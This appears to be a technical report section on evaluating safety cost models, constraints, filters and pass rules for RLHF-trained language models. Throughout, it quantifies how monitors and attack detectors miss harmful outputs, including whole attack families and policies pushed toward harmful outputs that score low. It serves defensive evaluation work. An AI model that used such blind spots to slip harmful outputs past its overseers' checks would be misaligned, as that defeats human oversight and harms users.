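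Harms in the same category can differ widely in severity. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a privacy violation can be anything from revealing a friend's contact details to leaking millions of people's records. A tester should measure recall separately on the severe cases in each category, since good recall on many mild cases can hide missed severe ones.

### Remedies and their false alarms

Of the usual remedies, only labelling more examples can improve how the cost model ranks outputs, but it can be expensive. If halving the error took ten times as much data, as in the image study, halving it for the child abuse category would take about 15,000 more labels.

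New examples should include harmless text on the same subject, or the cost model may learn to treat the subject itself as harmful and flag more harmless text. OpenAI used matched sentences for an earlier moderation model. A phrase such as "is selfish" followed either the name of a demographic group, making the sentence hateful, or the name of an object, making it safe. With 69,000 such examples, the average area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

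Training a separate score for each category creates another problem, because a rare category has few positive examples and a huge number of negative ones. In training ICG, Ovalle and colleagues used each harmful example as a negative for at most one unrelated category. They also capped the number of these negatives in each category at its number of positives. Safe examples still counted as negatives for every category.

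*A separate threshold* is cheaper, and Ovalle and colleagues suggest setting one for each category. To see the cost, suppose that harmless outputs have an average cost score of −6, that weapons instructions average 0.76, and that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. A cut-off of zero catches 60% of the weapons instructions, and a cut-off of −3.1 catches 90%. If 2,000 of every million outputs are harmless answers about weapons, the results are:

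| Cut-off | Weapons instructions caught per million outputs | False alarms per million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for all outputs | 12 of 20 | 22,700 |
| −3.1 for weapons, 0 for the rest | 18 of 20 | 23,000 |
| −3.1 for all outputs | 18 of 20 | 165,000 |

A separate threshold adds only about 300 false alarms, but they all affect people who ask harmless questions about weapons. The model flags 17% of the answers to those questions, up from 2%.

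Separate thresholds for each category work only if the system can identify the category. ICG caught 84 of 110 harmful requests about illegal activities using its highest score in any category, but only 73 using the score for illegal activities. The system should therefore flag an output if any category's score is above that category's threshold.

A separate threshold also has little effect when the constraint is on the average cost score. Lowering the cut-off for weapons to −3.1 is the same as adding 3.1 to the score of every output on that topic. Since only about 2,000 outputs in a million are affected, the average rises by less than 0.01.

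*A separate constraint for each category* addresses this problem. If harmless outputs score −6 and harmful ones +4, the policy could answer every weapons question harmfully and still have an overall average of −5.98, far below a limit of −3. Developers can instead require that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\mid x \text{ in topic } c\big] + d_c \le 0$$

for each topic c, with its own limit and its own multiplier λ. A limit of −5.9 for weapons would then allow harm in at most 1% of answers on that topic.

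Each multiplier needs enough data to be useful. If 0.2% of prompts are about weapons, 77% of training batches of 128 prompts contain none, so developers have to oversample the topic in training as well as in tests. False alarms also have a larger effect with a multiplier than with a threshold. If the cost model gives harmless answers about weapons an average score of −2 and the limit is −3, the multiplier keeps rising until the policy produces lower-scoring answers, which may mean refusing harmless questions.

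A simpler alternative is to combine category scores into one cost. In *BeaverTails*, Ji and colleagues tested this by replacing the cost model with 14 classifiers and using either the average or the highest of their probabilities as the cost. Averaging dilutes a single serious harm. If one classifier gives a 95% probability and the other 13 give 1%, the average is 8%. Taking the highest probability avoids this but lets false alarms add up across classifiers. If each classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and their errors are independent, 13% of harmless outputs get at least one flag.

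GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with the starting model on harmlessness. The policy trained with the ordinary cost model won 82.6% of comparisons, compared with 64.5% for the policy trained on the highest probability and 59.1% for the one trained on the average. All three used a single constraint, so the experiment does not show how well separate constraints would work. Separate constraints would also be subject to the cost model's errors, so a limit on weapons would still favour any weapons instructions that score below harmless answers.

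## Setting the threshold and the pass rule

Once testers have measured a cost model's errors, someone has to decide whether to release the policy trained against it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents High-Confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), which bases this decision on a statistical test of the average cost score.

### A pass rule for the average score

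HC-RLHF divides the prompts into two sets and uses one for training and the other for a final test. The training constraint is deliberately pessimistic:

$$\bar C + K s \le \tau$$

Here C̄ is the policy's average cost score, s is the standard deviation of the scores and τ is the limit. K depends on the confidence required and the sample sizes. With the paper's settings (a batch of 128 responses and 4,000 test prompts), K is about 0.5, so if the scores have a standard deviation of 6, the policy has to average about three points below the limit.

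The final test takes one response to each of m held-out prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average:

$$U = \bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

where δ is the accepted chance of error and t comes from Student's t distribution. If U is at or below τ, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can go back to an earlier model. With 4,000 prompts, δ at 0.1 and a standard deviation of 6, U is only 0.12 above the measured average.

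In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a limit of zero, HC-RLHF never returned a policy with an average cost above the limit. This is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just inside the permitted 10%. All 30 candidates passed the final test, so the trials do not show how well the test rejects bad policies.

The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model once at each of five limits. Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. The training margin could explain this, and developers could get a similar margin with Safe RLHF by setting a lower limit. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29, so the lower scores probably reflected some reduction in harm.

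### What the bound leaves out

The bound accounts for sampling error in the average score but not for errors in the individual scores. If harmful outputs score −2 by mistake and harmless ones score −6, as in an earlier example, a policy whose outputs are harmful 70% of the time has an upper bound of −3.16 with 4,000 prompts. This is below a limit of −3, so the policy passes. Using more prompts would reduce the sampling error, but the policy would still pass because the scores would still be wrong.

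The t bound also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. This is a good approximation for 4,000 ordinary cost scores, which span a few dozen points. It is least accurate when rare outputs contribute much of the average (heavy tails), as they may if developers weight costs by severity. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 has a cost of 10,000 and the rest have a cost of zero, so the true average is 1. A sample of 4,000 contains none of the high-cost outputs 67% of the time, and its average, standard deviation and upper bound are then all zero. If the limit is 0.5, this policy is unsafe, but a test meant to pass unsafe policies at most 10% of the time would pass it 67% of the time.

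The paper offers an alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any distribution of costs between known limits a and b. It adds

$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

to the average. For scores between −25 and 25, this is 0.85 instead of 0.12. For costs between 0 and 10,000 it is 170, so even a harmless policy would fail at any useful limit.

### Bounding harm with many scores and few labels

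A bound on harm itself requires human labels. The cost model can still help, because its predictions on unlabelled outputs carry some information about how common harm is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. Let f be the predicted chance of harm and Y the human label, with 1 for harmful. With N unlabelled outputs and n labelled ones, the estimated harm rate is

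$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{Y-f}^2}{n}+\frac{s_f^2}{N}}$$

where s_{Y−f} is the standard deviation of the prediction errors and s_f that of the predictions. The second sum corrects the average prediction by the average error on labelled outputs. Poor predictions widen the interval but don't bias the estimate.

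Suppose the average predicted harm over 50,000 on-policy outputs is 0.8%. On 2,000 labelled outputs, observed harm exceeds predicted harm by 0.6 percentage points on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The corrected estimate of average harm is therefore 1.4%. Its standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, nearly all of it from the labelled sample, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.4% + 1.645 × 0.22%, or about 1.8%. The policy passes a 2% limit but fails a 1% limit. Without the correction, a tester would have reported 0.8% and passed the policy at the 1% limit.

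The predictions save few labels here. By the rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), the share of labels saved is about equal to R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain. R² is about 0.28 in the example, so reaching the same precision without the predictions would take a sample of about 2,760 labels.

The normal approximation needs checking here too. A rate of 1.4% means about 28 harmful outputs among the 2,000, and the exact upper bound from those labels alone is 1.9%, so the policy still narrowly passes at 2%. When harm is rarer, the approximation can fail badly. If none of the 2,000 were harmful and the predictions had a standard deviation of one percentage point, the combined formula would give an upper bound of about 0.04%, but the labels alone can rule out only rates above 0.15%. Testers should use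 the exact bound whenever the labelled sample contains few harmful outputs.

The labelled outputs also have to be a random sample from the same policy and prompts as the unlabelled ones, or be weighted to correct for how testers chose them. The predictions have to be independent of the labels, so developers can't recalibrate the cost model on the 2,000 labels and then reuse them to compute the bound.

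Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, choose which outputs to label as they go, favouring those with the least certain predictions, and reweight the results to keep the estimate unbiased. They found that their basic variance formula sometimes made intervals too narrow when there were few labels, and added a correction. Choosing outputs this way is risky when harm is rare. Unless testers also reserve some labels for random outputs, an output scored at −6 is 200 times less likely to be chosen than one scored at 0 under their uncertainty measure. A harmful output that the model confidently scored as harmless could then be missing from the sample, or dominate the estimate if it is chosen.

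An automated judge's verdicts can replace the cost model's predictions. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) measure a judge's error rates on a small human-labelled set, then adjust the pass mark for those errors and the uncertainty in measuring them. They also derive when this beats using the human labels alone. For a policy with a true harm rate of 0.5% and a limit of 1%, a judge that catches 90% of harm does so only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.2%. In their tests, which included Alpaca-7B's responses to Safe RLHF prompts, prediction-powered methods usually did better at recognising policies that met the limit.

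### Writing the rule

The rule should require evidence that harm is below the limit. If it required only a lack of evidence that harm is above the limit, a policy could always pass by being tested on a very small sample. In the example, the policy would fail a 1.5% limit even though its estimated harm is 1.4%. If further labels confirmed that estimate, the policy would need around 30,000 of them to pass.

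A strict rule also fails some acceptable policies. With 2,000 labels and a 2% limit, a policy with a true rate of 1.4% fails about 15% of the time, so developers will be tempted to test again. But a policy with a true rate of exactly 2% has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. Testers should decide in advance how many attempts to allow and divide the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among them. Feng and colleagues note that choosing a judge on the same data as the final test inflates this error in the same way.

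One limit is seldom enough, so besides total harm, the rule can set limits for severe harm and for each harm category. If the policy must pass every test at the 95% level, no correction for multiple tests is needed to protect the public, because a policy that breaks any one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that limit's test. However, adding tests raises the chance of failing a good policy. How low the limits should be depends on the use. Chittepu and colleagues give the example of a medical system that needs near-zero tolerance for harmful output, while a general assistant might be allowed more risk in return for being more helpful.

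### Conformal thresholds

A release decision often includes a cut-off cost score above which a filter blocks outputs. Developers can set the cut-off by conformal prediction, as described earlier. If they use the tenth-lowest score among 199 labelled harmful outputs, the filter has at least a 95% chance of catching a new harmful output that is exchangeable with those 199.

That 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. For about one set in twenty, the cut-off would catch less than roughly 92% of harmful outputs. Testers who want 95% confidence that their own cut-off catches at least 95% have to use the fifth-lowest score instead, which causes more false alarms.

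Conf-Guard, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, applies the method to whole conversations. It scores each turn and stops the conversation when the score crosses the threshold. The guarantee held in all 78 combinations of dataset, setting and classifier that they tried, but the price in needless refusals varied greatly. These results are for attacks by human red-teamers and harmless conversations from real chatbot users, with WildGuard as the underlying classifier:

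| Harmless conversations stopped | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1% | 75% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 15% | 19% |

The success rates have margins of eight to eleven points. Guaranteeing that 95% of such attacks fail would evidently require stopping well over 15% of harmless conversations. On one set of machine-generated attacks, the best version let only 3.4% succeed while stopping 5% of harmless conversations.

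Zhang and colleagues then deliberately broke exchangeability by calibrating on 10 of their 13 attack strategies and testing on the other three. The guarantee held for most classifiers and scores but failed for some, including those built on LlamaPromptGuard 2. This was a fairly easy test because the same language model generated all the attacks, on the same range of topics. A policy trained against the cost model is likely to be a harder test.

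### From curated data to real traffic

A threshold that meets a false-alarm limit on one set of prompts can also fail to meet it on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a language model's internal signals to identify attacks. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to prompts from real users. On WildChat, one collection of these prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%.

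The detector most like a cost model is a linear probe, a single layer fitted to the model's internal representations. The table gives its false alarms on a second collection of real prompts, ToxicChat, and its average detection rate over twelve kinds of attack:

| Model | False alarms, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
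| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% or less, but the probe then missed far more attacks. Much of its apparent accuracy had depended on flagging three or four times as many harmless prompts as intended.

Averaging over attacks also hid large gaps in detection. The MTK detector on Llama-3 ranked one type of attack above harmless prompts 92% of the time, but caught only 0.2% of those attacks at the 5% setting. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. A small error in the threshold can therefore determine whether a system catches an entire type of attack. The size of this effect may differ for cost models, because they score responses and these detectors score prompts.

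### After a failed test

Suppose the policy with a 1.4% harm rate has to meet a 1% limit. The right response depends on where its harmful outputs fall on the cost scale. This invented breakdown, per 100,000 outputs, matches the earlier example:

| Cost score | Outputs | Predicted harmful | Actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 350 | 315 | 320 |
| −2 to 0 | 700 | 190 | 250 |
| −4 to −2 | 3,000 | 150 | 400 |
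| Below −4 | 95,950 | 145 | 430 |

*A stricter cut-off* is the quickest remedy. Human review of doubtful outputs can spare users some of the refusals:

| Response | Harmful outputs that reach users | Harmless outputs refused | Outputs people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Block above 0 | 1,080 | 30 | 0 |
| Block above −2 | 830 | 480 | 0 |
| Block above −4 | 430 | 3,080 | 0 |
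| Block above 0, review from −4 to 0 | 430 | 30 | 3,700 |

Blocking outputs that score above −2 brings the harm rate down to 0.83%, but with 2,000 labels the upper bound on that rate would still be above 1%. Blocking above −4 should pass, but it blocks about 3% of all harmless outputs, more than three for every harmful one it stops. A lower limit in training may also increase refusals, and it puts more pressure on the policy to produce harmful outputs that score below −4.

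*Human review* avoids nearly all the refusals if reviewers recognise every harm. But it delays the answers, and a service producing 10 million outputs a day would need 370,000 reviews daily. It suits small deployments, or a narrow topic where mistakes have serious consequences.

Recalibration would raise the predicted risk for outputs scoring between −4 and −2 from 5% to 13%, so this policy would correctly fail a limit on average predicted harm. Developers could then use the more accurate risk estimates to choose a cut-off or continue training. But recalibration would not stop any harmful outputs by itself, and the 400 in that band would still be mixed in with 2,600 harmless ones.

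*New labels and retraining* are the only way to catch the 430 harmful outputs below −4 without reviewing or refusing nearly everything. This option takes the longest, and the new cost model needs a full test because improving it on one kind of harm can make it worse on others. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of these with examples of the attack MTK had missed on Llama-3, its detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average on the other eleven kinds fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change made detection of that attack worse and cut the average on the others from 47% to under 10%.

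In this example, developers should hold back the release, or limit it to a small group of users with review, while they collect labels from the low-scoring outputs. If nearly all the harm were above −2, a new cut-off might be enough.

### What a test report should state

An outside reader needs the following to judge a claim that a policy passed:

1. The exact versions of the policy and cost model, the form of the constraint, its limit, and the settings used to generate responses.
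2. The pass rule, the date when the testers fixed it, and every earlier attempt, including failures.
3. What "harmful" meant to the annotators, who they were, how often they agreed on harmful cases, and their estimated error rates.
4. Where the prompts came from, how closely they match real use, and the number of responses to each, since the results of Angell and colleagues make one clean response per prompt weak evidence.
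5. How testers chose the outputs for labelling, with any filters and weights.
6. The estimated harm rate and its upper bound, the method behind the bound, and the number of harmful outputs in the labelled sample.
7. Predicted and observed harm in each score band, with separate figures for the top 1% and the lowest band.
8. Missed harm by category and by attack family, with counts, and which families the developers had never used in training or calibration.
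9. The share of harmless outputs refused at the cut-off in actual use, measured on real traffic.
10. Every severe harm that testers found by any route, with its cost score.
11. Data that served more than one purpose, such as labels used both to recalibrate the cost model and to test it.
12. Changes to the policy, cost model, filter or prompts since the test, and what would trigger a new one.
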